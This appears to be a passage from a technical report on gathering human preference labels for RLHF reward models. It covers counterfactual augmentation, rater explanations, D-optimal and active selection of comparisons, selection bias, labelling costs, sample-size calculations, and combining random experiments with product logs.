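Some researchers edit responses and decide for themselves which version should be preferred. This is a form of *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds invented examples to a training set. It can closely resemble the experiments on raters, since both start with pairs that differ in one feature, but it produces no new evidence about what people prefer.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) uses this method to reduce reward models' bias toward long answers. The researchers took 50,000 existing comparisons in which the longer response was preferred. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the responses at different lengths, keeping the content the same, and an existing reward model scored the new versions. The researchers classed a pair as biased if changing the length reversed the reward model's choice in more than half of the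 tests for that pair. About 47% of pairs met this definition.

When a response A beat a shorter response B but lost after GPT-4o-mini cut it to B's length, the researchers added B and the shortened A to the training data as a pair, with B as the winner. They also added pairs in which A beats a version of itself that is the same length but has worse content.

No person judged any of these new pairs. The labels depend on the reward model's choice between two equally long responses reflecting the quality of their content, and on GPT-4o-mini shortening an answer without removing anything useful. An automated filter checked the edits but rejected at most about 1% of them, so either the edits were very good or the filter was lenient. If shortening did remove a helpful example, B might deserve to beat the shortened A, but the original vote for A would not have come from a bias towards length.

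The researchers tested reward models on Chatbot Arena votes in which people had preferred a much shorter answer. The original reward model agreed with those people 24.9% of the time. Retraining with this method raised agreement to 49.3%, a large improvement but only about the level of guessing. A language model trained with the new rewards wrote answers about 55% as long as those from a model trained with the old rewards. Its score on AlpacaEval, an automated test that adjusts for length, rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

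Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried augmentation, and their human judgements show where the assumed labels go wrong. They took comparisons in which neither response had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response, and kept the original winner. This teaches a reward model that adding the feature never makes a losing response win. The model's disagreement with human raters fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

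These two increases are small enough to be chance, but an increase for structure is expected, because people in the rater study liked structured answers and the augmented data trained the model to score them lower. Without the human labels, the researchers could have seen that the model favored lists less and counted that as a success.

A company may still have good reasons to assign labels itself. It might want its chatbot to avoid flattery even if users enjoy it, much as Meta wanted to keep appropriate refusals that received few hearts. The company should keep these labels separate from the records of what people chose, because a later developer could otherwise mistake the company's policy for a finding about users.

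### Asking raters for their reasons

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend asking people to briefly explain their choices. A vote alone for one of two answers about treating a burn could have many reasons, but a remark such as "the other one tells you to use ice" rules most of them out. Explanations can also suggest features that researchers had not thought of editing. The robot study described earlier gives some reason for optimism, since a reward model that learned from stated reasons kept improving with more data after standard models had stopped.

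People often don't know why they prefer something. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some answers to a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the prompt. Their poor overall impression seems to have affected their specific criticisms. Similarly, someone won over by a confident tone might sincerely say they chose the answer for its accuracy.

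Asking raters for reasons can change which response they choose. In the same study, raters who first checked answers for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of raters who had not seen the list. A developer can reduce this problem by recording the vote before asking for the reason. Asking only a random half of the raters for reasons would also show whether expecting to explain a vote changes how people vote.

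Similarly, experts may recognise good work without being able to list what makes it good. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers also scored the legal documents against detailed criteria written by other legal experts. The scores put pairs of documents in the intended order only 54% of the time, compared with 67% for direct comparisons, and took more than twice as long to produce. Yang and colleagues tested only one set of criteria for each task, so better criteria might narrow the gap, but the result is a reason for caution about replacing direct comparisons with scores against criteria.

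A stated reason is more credible if it helps predict the person's other choices. *From Weights to Words* (2026) applies this kind of test in experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people in each. A model infers each person's preferences from their choices and describes those preferences in plain language, and the person responds to the description. The researchers then check whether the responses improve the model's predictions of choices it has not seen.

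A rater's stated reason may predict their choices well without causing them. A rater who says they like bullet points may consistently choose answers with bullet points because those answers are also better organised. To test this, a developer can turn the bullet points into ordinary sentences, keep the order and wording as close to the original as possible, and ask other raters to choose between the two versions.

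## Choosing the comparisons that reveal most

Testing every feature of every answer with edited pairs would take far more labels than most developers can buy, so active selection concentrates the budget on the most informative comparisons.

An informative comparison can still be confounded. In the jargon example, the experts' votes raised jargon's share on niche prompts from the true 55% to 75%. Suppose the developer uses an active selection rule to decide which chats get a side-by-side vote, and the rule selects more niche prompts because the reward model's predictions for them are uncertain. Experts still cast most of the votes on those prompts, so the developer reaches the wrong figure of 75% with fewer labels than before. The developer can avoid this by choosing informative comparisons and then selecting the raters at random.

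### How much one comparison can teach

Fisher information measures how much a label helps in estimating a reward model's unknown parameters. Suppose a list of numbers φ(x, y) describes each response, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers with unknown weights w. Let d be the first response's list minus the second's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first response wins with probability p = sigmoid(w · d).

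If the label ℓ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, a small change in the weights alters the log-probability of the label at the rate (ℓ − p)d. The Fisher information is the average square of that rate. Since (ℓ − p)² averages p(1 − p), the result is

information = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

Here d dᵀ is the outer product of d with itself, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the ith and jth differences. Liu, Shi and Sun give the same formula in their survey.

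The first factor is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to win and 0.0099 when one wins 99% of the time, so if the second factor is the same, one evenly matched comparison is as informative as about 25 lopsided ones. The second factor is zero for any feature on which the two responses match, and it quadruples when the difference between them on that feature doubles.

These factors conflict, because responses that differ more are usually further apart in reward. The table shows the effect when the responses differ in one feature whose true weight is 1.

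| Difference in the feature | Better response wins | p(1 − p) | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.249 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

The most informative comparison here is one that the better response wins 92% of the time. With several features, a developer can find even more informative comparisons by choosing pairs that differ a lot on each feature but are nearly equal overall. Pairs in which one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better often meet this description.

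The information matrices from separate labels add up, and with many labels the inverse of the total gives the variances of the estimated weights. A D-optimal design picks the comparisons that maximise the determinant of the total, a single number that summarises the matrix. A larger determinant means that a smaller range of weights remains compatible with the labels.

### Two features that usually agree

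Suppose the two responses in each pair differ on two features, such as truthfulness and instruction-following. Each feature gets a score of +1 if the first response is better on it and −1 if the second is. The product of the two scores is +1 when the same response is better on both features and −1 when each response is better on one. If the product is −1 in a share q of pairs, it averages 1 − 2q.

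When people are nearly indifferent, p(1 − p) is about one quarter, so n labels give a total information of

(n/4) × [1, 1 − 2q; 1 − 2q, 1]

where the semicolon separates the two rows of the grid. Inverting it gives each weight a variance of

(4/n) / (1 − (1 − 2q)²) = 1 / (nq(1 − q))

A balanced design, with q at 50%, has a variance of 4/n. A log in which the features disagree in only 5% of pairs has a variance of about 21/n, so it needs about 5.3 times as many labels to reach the same variance.

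| Share of pairs where the features disagree | Variance of each weight | Labels needed to match 1,000 balanced ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4/n | 1,000 |
| 20% | 6.25/n | 1,563 |
| 5% | 21/n | 5,263 |
| 1% | 101/n | 25,253 |

The variance is infinite at q = 0, where there is no overlap at all, as in the brevity example. When gaps vary in size, the corresponding penalty is 1/(1 − correlation²). This is also about 5.3 at a correlation of 0.9, the strongest that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested on UltraFeedback.

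When q is 5%, the log gives a more precise estimate of the sum of the two weights than the balanced design does, with a variance of 4.2/n instead of 8/n. But its estimate of the difference between them has a variance of 80/n, ten times that of the balanced design. A model fitted to this log can therefore predict ordinary votes well and still leave the developer unsure which feature matters more.

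If unlabelled pairs are plentiful, a developer can fix this with few labels by choosing which pairs to label. Out of 20,000 unlabelled pairs, about 1,000 would have features that disagree, and a random sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 of these. Labelling 500 disagreeing and 500 agreeing pairs instead gives the same precision as labelling 5,263 random pairs.

The developer has to know which pairs disagree before anyone votes. Real reward models use thousands of unnamed numbers (4,096 for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model) instead of two named features, and those numbers can change during training. Liu, Shi and Sun caution that researchers have not fully studied how well design formulas work under these conditions.

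### Planning a whole batch in advance

Developers can choose all their comparisons before collecting any labels. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) argue in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* that this suits normal practice, because waiting for each label before choosing the next comparison is impractical.

In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) turn the idea into a procedure called Dope. It converts every answer into a list of numbers and calculates the differences between the answers to each question. It then works out how often to ask each question to make the determinant as large as possible, draws questions in those proportions, and fits the reward model once the labels are collected. The probabilities p are unknown at the start, so the method replaces p(1 − p) with a lower bound and uses only the differences. The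 team also tried a more adaptive version, but it brought no benefit for pairs.

Choosing questions at random can miss an essential one. In an extreme example from the paper, only one of 2,000 questions has an answer with a particular feature. A developer who makes 1,000 random draws has a 61% chance of never asking that question. The optimal design gives it half of the labels, because there are two weights to estimate and only that question provides information about the second.

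The team tested Dope on 2,000 questions from Nectar, each with five answers, and 2,000 from Anthropic's comparisons. On Nectar, Dope needed 150 rankings to reach the accuracy that the best competing method reached with 500. On Anthropic's questions, it needed 300 labels instead of 1,000. The raters were simulated, and their preferences depended only on the 100 or 36 numbers that the method used to describe each answer. Real people care about many things those numbers leave out, so the threefold reduction in labels is probably a best case.

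Scheid and colleagues prove that a similar design is close to the best possible in the worst case, again assuming that rewards are a weighted sum of known features. They also explain that comparing the two best answers may reveal little, because d is small if both are excellent for the same reasons.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal designs ignore whether the winner is already clear. Suppose the plausible reward gap between two responses runs from 1 to 3 for one pair and from −0.2 to 0.4 for another. The first range is wider, so a rule that targets the greatest uncertainty would request labels for that pair, even though its first response is almost certainly better. Their greedy rule scores each pair by subtracting the size of the estimated gap from half the width of the range. The first pair scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the second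 scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the rule selects the second.

In theory, the greedy rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based on width alone. With 100 unrelated features, one of which has a tenth of the effect of the others, the greedy rule needs about 200 labels and the width rule on the order of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. However, Zhao and Jun aim only to identify the winner of each pair, and training also depends on the size of the gap. With β at 0.25, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by 55, and a gap of 3 multiplies them by about 160,000. A developer could therefore have good reason to buy labels for the first pair.

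### Choosing the rater along with the comparison

Some raters pick the better response more consistently than others. A common way to model this multiplies the reward gap by the rater's consistency, c:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(c × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

If c is known, the information in a label becomes c² p(1 − p) d dᵀ. On an exact tie, a more consistent rater with c = 2 provides four times as much information as a rater with c = 1. On a pair with a reward gap of 2, the more consistent rater provides only about two thirds as much information as the other, because they pick the better response 98% of the time, which leaves little to learn from their label. It therefore helps to choose the comparison and the rater together, giving close calls to the more consistent rater and easier ones to the other.

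Liu, Shi and Sun developed a method of this kind called dual active learning. It lets a rater's consistency vary with the type of prompt, so a cardiologist might be treated as reliable on heart disease but not on tax. It uses D-optimality to select conversations and raters together.

This works well for questions with a right answer, such as the safe dose of a drug. It is risky for questions of taste, because the model has one reward for everybody and lets raters differ only in how reliably they follow it. In the jargon example, the model could treat the novices' dislike of jargon as unreliability and send the niche questions to experts. That would recreate the link between raters and prompts that a lottery removes, and jargon would win 80% of the votes, the rate among experts alone.

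### Asking where an ensemble disagrees

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people will prefer one answer to another for two different reasons, which can't be distinguished from that number alone. People may be evenly divided, in which case another vote would barely change the prediction. Or the model may not have learned enough about this sort of answer, and a few votes could change the prediction a lot.

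An ensemble of many reward models, trained on the same labels from different random starting settings, can show whether an average prediction of 50% reflects agreement or disagreement among the models. If all of them predict 50% for a pair, the variance of their predictions is zero. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50% but the variance is 0.16, and a label would help show which half is right.

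Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this rule, which they call infomax, on 100 candidate responses per prompt in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). Another rule, double Thompson sampling, did better. It picks an ensemble member at random and takes the response that member scores highest, then repeats this with another member to find a second response. Both responses therefore have some chance of being the best, whereas infomax can use labels to establish exactly how bad a poor response is.

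DeepMind returned to the rule of greatest disagreement in a larger experiment. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a version of Gemma, one of Google's open models, with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the procedure was:

1. The current language model writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs.
2. Each of 100 ensemble members predicts who would win each pair.
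3. The pair with the greatest variance in those predictions goes to the rater.
4. After every 64 labels, the reward model, the ensemble and the language model all update.

The ensemble members share one large network and differ only in small add-ons, which make up less than 5% of the total parameters. Part of each add-on is random and never changes, which keeps the members' predictions different until training on the labels brings them together.

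In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asked whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. Under the rule, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched ordinary offline training with 200,000. Offline training collects every label on the starting model's responses before it updates the model, so the tenfold reduction in labels reflects both selection and continually fresh responses. The reduction also depends on a small constant that the team added to each training signal, which stopped online training from collapsing after a certain point.

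To isolate the effect of selection, one has to compare the method with another version in the same study. That version also updates after every 64 labels and draws 16 responses, but sends the rater two of them at random. Asghari and colleagues credit both online training and selection with large gains. They plot the two versions' results as curves but don't state how many labels selection alone saved. According to their review, earlier studies of active exploration reported label savings of two to five times.

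The paper's most striking claim, a 1,000-fold reduction in labels, is an extrapolation. The team fitted curves to its results and extended them until a million selected labels were predicted to match a billion offline ones. The offline curve is based on 200,000 labels, so the forecast extends to 5,000 times as many.

A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied every label in place of human raters, and the same model graded the results. Its choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, like those of a single rater with one set of preferences. Because the experiment had no experts and novices who could disagree, its result is evidence about reducing the number of labels needed, not about confounding.

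### When random pairs did as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared active with random selection of what to label and found no consistent gain from active selection. They trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with online direct preference optimisation, collecting labels on the current model's responses throughout. The active and random versions had the same labelling budget and differed only in selection method.

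The table shows results for training models to be harmless, with two of the stronger AI judges. Each figure is how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's, averaged over three runs.

| Judge | Model | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | Llama, 3 billion | 77.1% | 72.7% |
| Skywork | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork | Gemma, 2 billion | 73.6% | 72.7% |
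| GPT-5-mini | Llama, 3 billion | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma, 2 billion | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Random choice did better in five of the six rows. The 19-point gap for Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance, since individual runs varied by only about one point.

Active selection did help where training was fragile. With two other judges, training on randomly chosen pairs lowered the small Gemma model's scores on seven standard tests of ability by an average of 10 to 12 points, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, the scores barely fell. A collapsed model could still have a high win rate. In one example, the win rate rose above 70% while the model ended up giving only empty responses.

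Selection was also slow. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random pairs. The extra time looks prohibitive when an AI judge supplies labels almost free. A developer who pays doctors or lawyers for each judgement might accept it if selection reduced the number of labels needed.

### Why the two results may differ

Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models already contain so much knowledge that nearly any sample of their responses is good enough to steer them. That cannot be the whole explanation, because DeepMind's Gemma was also a capable pretrained model.

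The selection rules differ more than their shared name suggests. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that first picks the prompts on which the model's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs from those prompts with the largest predicted reward gap. When the predicted gap is large, the model usually predicts the label correctly. At a gap of 4, the formula gives the higher-scoring response a 98% chance (p) of being preferred, and p(1 − p) is about one fourteenth of its value at a tie. Direct preference optimisation also changes a model very little when the label confirms its prediction.

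*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite of the idea that developers should look for disagreement and avoid large gaps. The researchers collected responses to the UltraFeedback prompts from 30 open models, used several rules to choose one pair per prompt, and had an AI judge label it. They used each resulting dataset both to fine-tune a language model directly and to train a separate reward model. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

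| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model, average of four tests | Reward model, one test |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| One member's favourite against another's least favourite | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a tiny one | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced worse fine-tuned models than choosing pairs at random. It produced reward models that were about as good, since the difference was under two points, which the team treats as noise on the reward model test. The two rules that select pairs with large gaps while allowing for uncertainty did well on both. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by those rules produced better models than fine-tuning on 60,000 random ones.

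The last row is the most revealing. For it, the researchers used no judge and declared the larger model's response the winner. These labels produced the best fine-tuned model but by far the worst reward model, so much of the improvement from fine-tuning cannot have come from learning what the judge preferred.

In direct preference optimisation, the label on a pair of responses indicates which one people prefer, and the texts give the model one response to imitate and one to avoid. Fisher information measures only how informative the label is. Two mediocre responses on which an ensemble disagrees may therefore be very useful for training a reward model but still be poor examples to imitate.

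DeepMind's method largely separates choosing pairs for the rater from choosing responses for training. It sends the most uncertain pair to the rater, but when it updates the language model it also uses the responses with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. This may be why choosing uncertain pairs worked there but failed for Melikidze and colleagues, though neither experiment tested this explanation.

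The source of the responses probably matters too. Melikidze and colleagues could pair a strong model's answer with a very weak one's, whereas Oh and colleagues could only pair responses from one small model at a time. Even the largest gap in quality among those responses may have been modest, and the model predicting the gap was the one still being trained.

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) changes how the model writes the responses instead of selecting among finished ones. It starts from the same formula as above, which favours pairs that are close in reward but different in the features the model can learn from. Half the time, it draws both responses from the current model as usual. Otherwise, it draws one from a version pushed further from the starting model and one from a version pulled back towards it. With β at 0.1, the first version adds 10% to the changes training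 has made so far, and the second removes 10%.

The method needs no ensemble, and generating the responses takes about 1.5 times the usual computation. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached the other methods' final scores with about 40% less training and therefore about 40% fewer labels. The trained model also ended closer to the starting model than it did with ordinary sampling (a divergence of 25 against 35). When labels arrived continuously, the method's final reward was only slightly higher than ordinary sampling's (−4.88 against −4.96), but its divergence was again lower.

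The 40% saving is much smaller than DeepMind's tenfold figure, but the methods it was measured against also used fresh responses. Both figures come from experiments with simulated raters. None of these experiments shows how many labels a developer would save with real people, who disagree with one another and get tired of choosing between responses of similar quality.

### Estimates from selected data

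Labels that are good for training a reward model can be misleading about users. In the jargon example, half of all prompts are niche, and jargon wins 75% of the votes on those and 35% on everyday prompts. Across the whole log it wins 55%, which happens to be the true share. Suppose an active rule now takes 80% of its comparisons from niche prompts. Jargon's overall share becomes

0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 35% = 67%

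The rule changed only the mix of prompts, not any user's preferences. A developer who knows the rule can correct for this by weighting the votes, as with logged feedback. Each vote on a niche prompt counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times and each vote on an everyday prompt counts 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times, which restores the 55%. The weights do not remove the confounding within each kind of prompt.

Weighting also requires that every comparison had some chance of being selected. A rule that always takes the pair with the greatest disagreement gives the other 119 pairs no chance. By the theorem behind Dope, an optimal design for 36 features never needs more than 666 different questions, so it could also exclude two thirds of a pool of 2,000.

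A subtler bias arises when earlier labels decide which labels to collect next. Suppose an answer would win exactly half its comparisons, but it gets a second comparison only if it wins the first. Half the time it loses the first and finishes with a win rate of 0%. A quarter of the time it wins both, for 100%, and a quarter of the time it wins and then loses, for 50%. Its average recorded win rate is 37.5%, even though every vote was fair, because a second comparison can offset a lucky first win but never an unlucky first loss.

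This is why Zhao and Jun's main algorithm collects a fresh set of labels at the end. It uses the first set to choose the comparisons, then has raters label the same comparisons again and fits the final reward model to the new labels alone. Their guarantee requires this step because the error bound behind it holds only if the choice of comparisons does not depend on the labels in the final estimate. The step roughly doubles the number of labels needed in the main stage.

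Selected comparisons also make a poor test set. A reward model that predicts 70% of ordinary votes correctly may get little more than half right on pairs chosen for being close. Its measured accuracy would then fall when the developer switched to active selection, even if the model had improved. Choosing one pair in ten at random would give the developer a consistent measure of progress and a sample that remains usable if a later model needs different comparisons.

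## The cost of experiments and ways to combine them with logs

An experiment needs people to read answers and choose between them, and the cost of that work limits how much a developer can learn from experiments. The rest has to come from the product's log, which grows as people use the product.

### What a comparison costs

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a frontier AI model's judgement costs less than a cent. Other published prices vary with the task and the rater. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators spent between ten seconds and five minutes on each pair. In *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues used a 2022 project that spent at least $60,000 to estimate what crowdworkers' comparisons would cost. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowdworkers did the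 simpler job of marking single TikTok comments for hate speech. Expert work takes longer. The physicians in *ProMedical* (2026) spent about half an hour on each pair because they also checked both answers against detailed criteria.

| Rater and task | Price per label |
|---|---|
| AI model, one hate-speech label | $0.001 |
| AI model, one comparison (Banerjee and colleagues) | $0.01–$0.02 |
| Crowdworker, one hate-speech label | $0.08 |
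| Trained annotator, one comparison (*Skywork-Reward-V2*) | $0.10–$0.70 |
| Crowdworker, one comparison (Banerjee and colleagues' estimate) | $1.30 |
| Physician, one comparison with criteria (*ProMedical*) | $4 |
| Lawyer, one comparison of legal documents (JudgmentBench) | $4 or $32 |

The lawyers' prices come from JudgmentBench, in which Yang and colleagues recorded a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. They valued that time at $125 an hour for lawyers recruited through a data company and $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms, who worked for free.

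Expert pay varies widely between studies. *ProMedical*'s physicians earned the equivalent of $8 an hour. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care, paid US physicians $200 an hour and other physicians $125. At $200 an hour, *ProMedical*'s half-hour task would cost $100.

### What design adds to the bill

Generating more candidate answers adds very little to the cost of collecting comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues spent $15.56 to generate more than 105,000 conversations, each ending in two candidate answers, with an eight-billion-parameter model. Suppose a developer buys 1,000 ordinary comparisons at $1 each. At the same generation cost, writing 16 candidates per prompt instead of two would add about $1 to the $1,000 bill. With a model a hundred times as expensive, it would add about $100.

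Editing is also cheap, since RATE's two rounds of rewriting cost about a quarter of a cent per text. Checking the edits costs much more. If a person checks every edited pair and takes as long as a rater does, the total cost doubles to $2,000. Checking 100 randomly chosen pairs costs $100, and if five of them are faulty, the fault rate among all the edits is probably between 2% and 11%.

Software can rotate raters at almost no cost, but matching raters to subjects requires paying specialists' rates. If 100 of the 1,000 pairs go to lawyers at $32 per pair, those 100 cost more than three times as much as the other 900 combined.

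Some of the work will also be unusable. Chang and colleagues, who recorded mouse movements and gaze, removed 24 of their 83 workers and 9.4% of the tasks, partly because the workers' summaries of their conversations were too weak. If each label costs $1, discarding 9.4% of them raises the price of a usable label to $1.10. Lambert expects buyers to throw away a larger share of the early batches in a contract, while they and the vendor are still settling the instructions.

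### How many comparisons an experiment needs

Suppose the developer wants to know whether people prefer answers with a certain feature. To tell a true win rate of 55% from 50%, the usual calculation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.05² = 784 comparisons

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A single vote has a variance of 0.25 when the answers are evenly matched, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Detecting a 60% win rate takes 196 comparisons, while detecting a 52.5% win rate takes 3,136.

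The calculation assumes independent votes, but votes from the same person tend to be similar. If each rater casts m votes with a correlation of ρ, the number of votes needed grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 votes per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95 and the experiment needs about 1,530 votes. Spreading the same number of votes across more raters therefore provides more information, but in Chang and colleagues' study, 27 people completed 80% of the tasks.

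Testing five features separately, such as length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness, takes 5 × 784 = 3,920 comparisons. A balanced factorial design tests them together. For each pair of answers, software randomly decides which answer gets each feature. One pair might compare a long, flattering answer in plain words with a short, neutral one full of jargon. Each vote counts towards all five estimates, because each of the other four features appears equally often in answers with and without the feature being estimated.

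If each feature alone would win 55% of votes, about 815 comparisons are enough to test all five. This is slightly more than 784 because answers that differ in five ways are less often evenly matched.

This saving requires that a writer or model can produce every combination of features without changing anything else, and that each feature's effect on the reward does not depend on the other features. In an earlier example, extra length hurt correct answers and helped incorrect ones. A design that always gives the two answers opposite features cannot detect such an interaction, because the interaction changes both rewards equally and cancels out.

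The developer can detect interactions by choosing each answer's features independently. The two answers then match on about half of the features, so the experiment needs roughly 1,600 comparisons, which is still less than half of 3,920.

With either approach, five tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm if no feature matters. Tightening the level to 1% per test raises the required sample size from 784 to about 1,170.

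### Waiting for the next batch

Active selection can't choose the next comparisons until it has the previous labels. DeepMind's procedure updates its models after every 64 labels, so 20,000 labels take 313 rounds. Its simulated rater answered immediately, but if human raters took a day per round, collecting the labels would take more than ten months.

Human labelling also takes time and advance planning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months. Lambert writes that buyers must book popular subjects such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and that vendors cannot easily postpone a collection because they have already planned their workforce.

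Larger batches reduce the time spent waiting for labels. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), the algorithm gathers unlabelled pairs until the information they could provide, measured by the determinant from D-optimal design, has grown by a set factor. It then picks the most informative pairs and requests all their labels at once. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs gathered. As a rough illustration, if each batch doubled the total number of labels, ten batches would increase it from 100 to 102,400.

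Their guarantee is less helpful for language models, because the permitted number of batches also grows in proportion to the number of features, and reward models use thousands. The experiments used synthetic preferences and a simulated cart balancing a pole. Batching also has a drawback, because the last labels in a large batch describe a model that training could already have improved.

### What raters and users bear

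Random assignment makes people judge answers to questions they would never ask. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer without holding a real opinion, or form one on the spot from cues in the task. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from feedback data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Those annotators may also have been careless or held different values, so the figure doesn't show how often annotators lacked a real opinion.

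Letting raters skip questions reduces this problem, but it brings back some selection. Yang and colleagues limited that selection. Their lawyers could skip tasks outside their expertise, but skipping did not change which of the two evaluation methods they had to use next, so they could not choose their method.

Live experiments can also give users worse answers. In Meta's test, users received replies from the less helpful versions trained on hearts. A company can limit this harm by showing the new version to fewer people. An experiment that splits 2,000 users equally exposes 1,000 of them to the new version. If only 5% receive it, the experiment needs about 10,500 users for the same precision but exposes only about 530. The larger total matters little to a company with many users, because the other 10,000 get the answers they would have had anyway.

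Requests for ratings interrupt people, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests reduce satisfaction. A company with many users can avoid asking anyone twice. If one user in five responds, collecting 784 ratings takes 3,920 requests, or one for every 255 users of a product with a million users. But a 20% response rate allows selection bias to return. A company would usually do better to ask 1,000 people and work hard to get 900 replies than to ask 4,500 people once and get the same number.

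Consent is simplest with hired raters, who know they are taking part in a study. *Sense and Sensitivity* obtained consent from its physicians even though the study was exempt from ethics review. Users of a product may not know that the company is testing two versions on them. A company that enrols only users who agree can still assign them versions at random and get a fair comparison, but the result applies to people who agree to experiments, who may be more patient with a bad answer than other users.

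### Using the labels again

A dataset costs less per use if later models can learn from it, but developers generally want comparisons of their current model's responses. Lambert writes that data often becomes outdated if a team can't fit it into its training pipeline immediately, and that companies have probably spent millions of dollars on data their final models never used.

Banerjee and colleagues found some value in older data. They trained three models of seven or eight billion parameters on Nvidia's HelpSteer3 comparisons, whose responses came from other models, and helpfulness improved steadily as they added more comparisons. All three were base models with little prior training as assistants, so a model already well trained as a chatbot would probably gain less.

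Actively selected data is riskier to reuse, because the best pairs for fine-tuning in *ActiveUltraFeedback* were the worst for training a reward model. If the team collecting the data records each comparison's chance of selection, a later team can reweight the data, within the limits described earlier.

### A small random sample beside a large log

A developer can use a small experiment to make a large log more useful, for instance by supplying the voting rates missing from the thumbs example. Suppose that log is scaled up to a million answers, with 12,000 approvals and 40,000 complaints. The company asks the recipients of 1,000 randomly chosen answers for a rating, nearly all reply, and 60% are satisfied. About 600,000 of the million answers therefore satisfied their readers, so satisfied users vote 2% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time.

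The company can apply these rates to later months. If the next million answers receive 14,000 approvals and 30,000 complaints, the estimate is 14,000 / 0.02 = 700,000 satisfied users and 30,000 / 0.10 = 300,000 dissatisfied ones. The total matches the number of answers, as it should if the rates still hold. If approvals had risen to 18,000, the total would have been 1.2 million, and the company would know that voting habits had changed and that it needed a new sample. The total can still match if changes in the two rates cancel out, so an occasional new sample is worthwhile anyway.

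A random sample can also correct the predictions of a model fit to the log. This is doubly robust estimation, except that the developer knows each reader's chance of being asked and doesn't have to estimate a voting rate. In the jargon example, the model predicts 75% from the log, but the figure among randomly chosen readers is 55%, so the developer subtracts 20 points from the prediction. Confounding in the log cannot bias the result as long as the random sample represents the same comparisons.

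The log adds precision, but often only a little. A model that predicts 70% of votes correctly and gives accurate probabilities explains about 16% of the variation in evenly split votes. At best, an estimate from 1,000 random votes is then as precise as one from about 1,190 votes without the model.

In *Prediction-Powered Data Fusion for Treatment Effect Estimation*, Jung and Yang (2026) extend this approach to estimating the effect of a treatment, such as a new style of answer. They blend the log's predictions into those from the experiment and average the log's predicted effects over the much larger group of people in the log. Confounding in the log does not bias the estimate, because outcomes from the randomized experiment correct the predictions. But the people in the log must resemble those in the experiment, or the analyst must reweight them correctly.

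Jung and Yang also prove limits on the gain. Blending in the log's predictions helps only if the experiment's own predictions are poor, for example because the experiment is small. Averaging over the log's larger population helps substantially only if the effect varies a lot from person to person. *When Does Trial-Real-World Data Fusion Improve Precision?* (2026) tested a related method for estimating the bias in outside data. In simulations, the method's advantage shrank as the trial grew and disappeared once the bias was moderate. In five real examples, the results did not justify claiming that the combined analysis was more precise than the trial alone.

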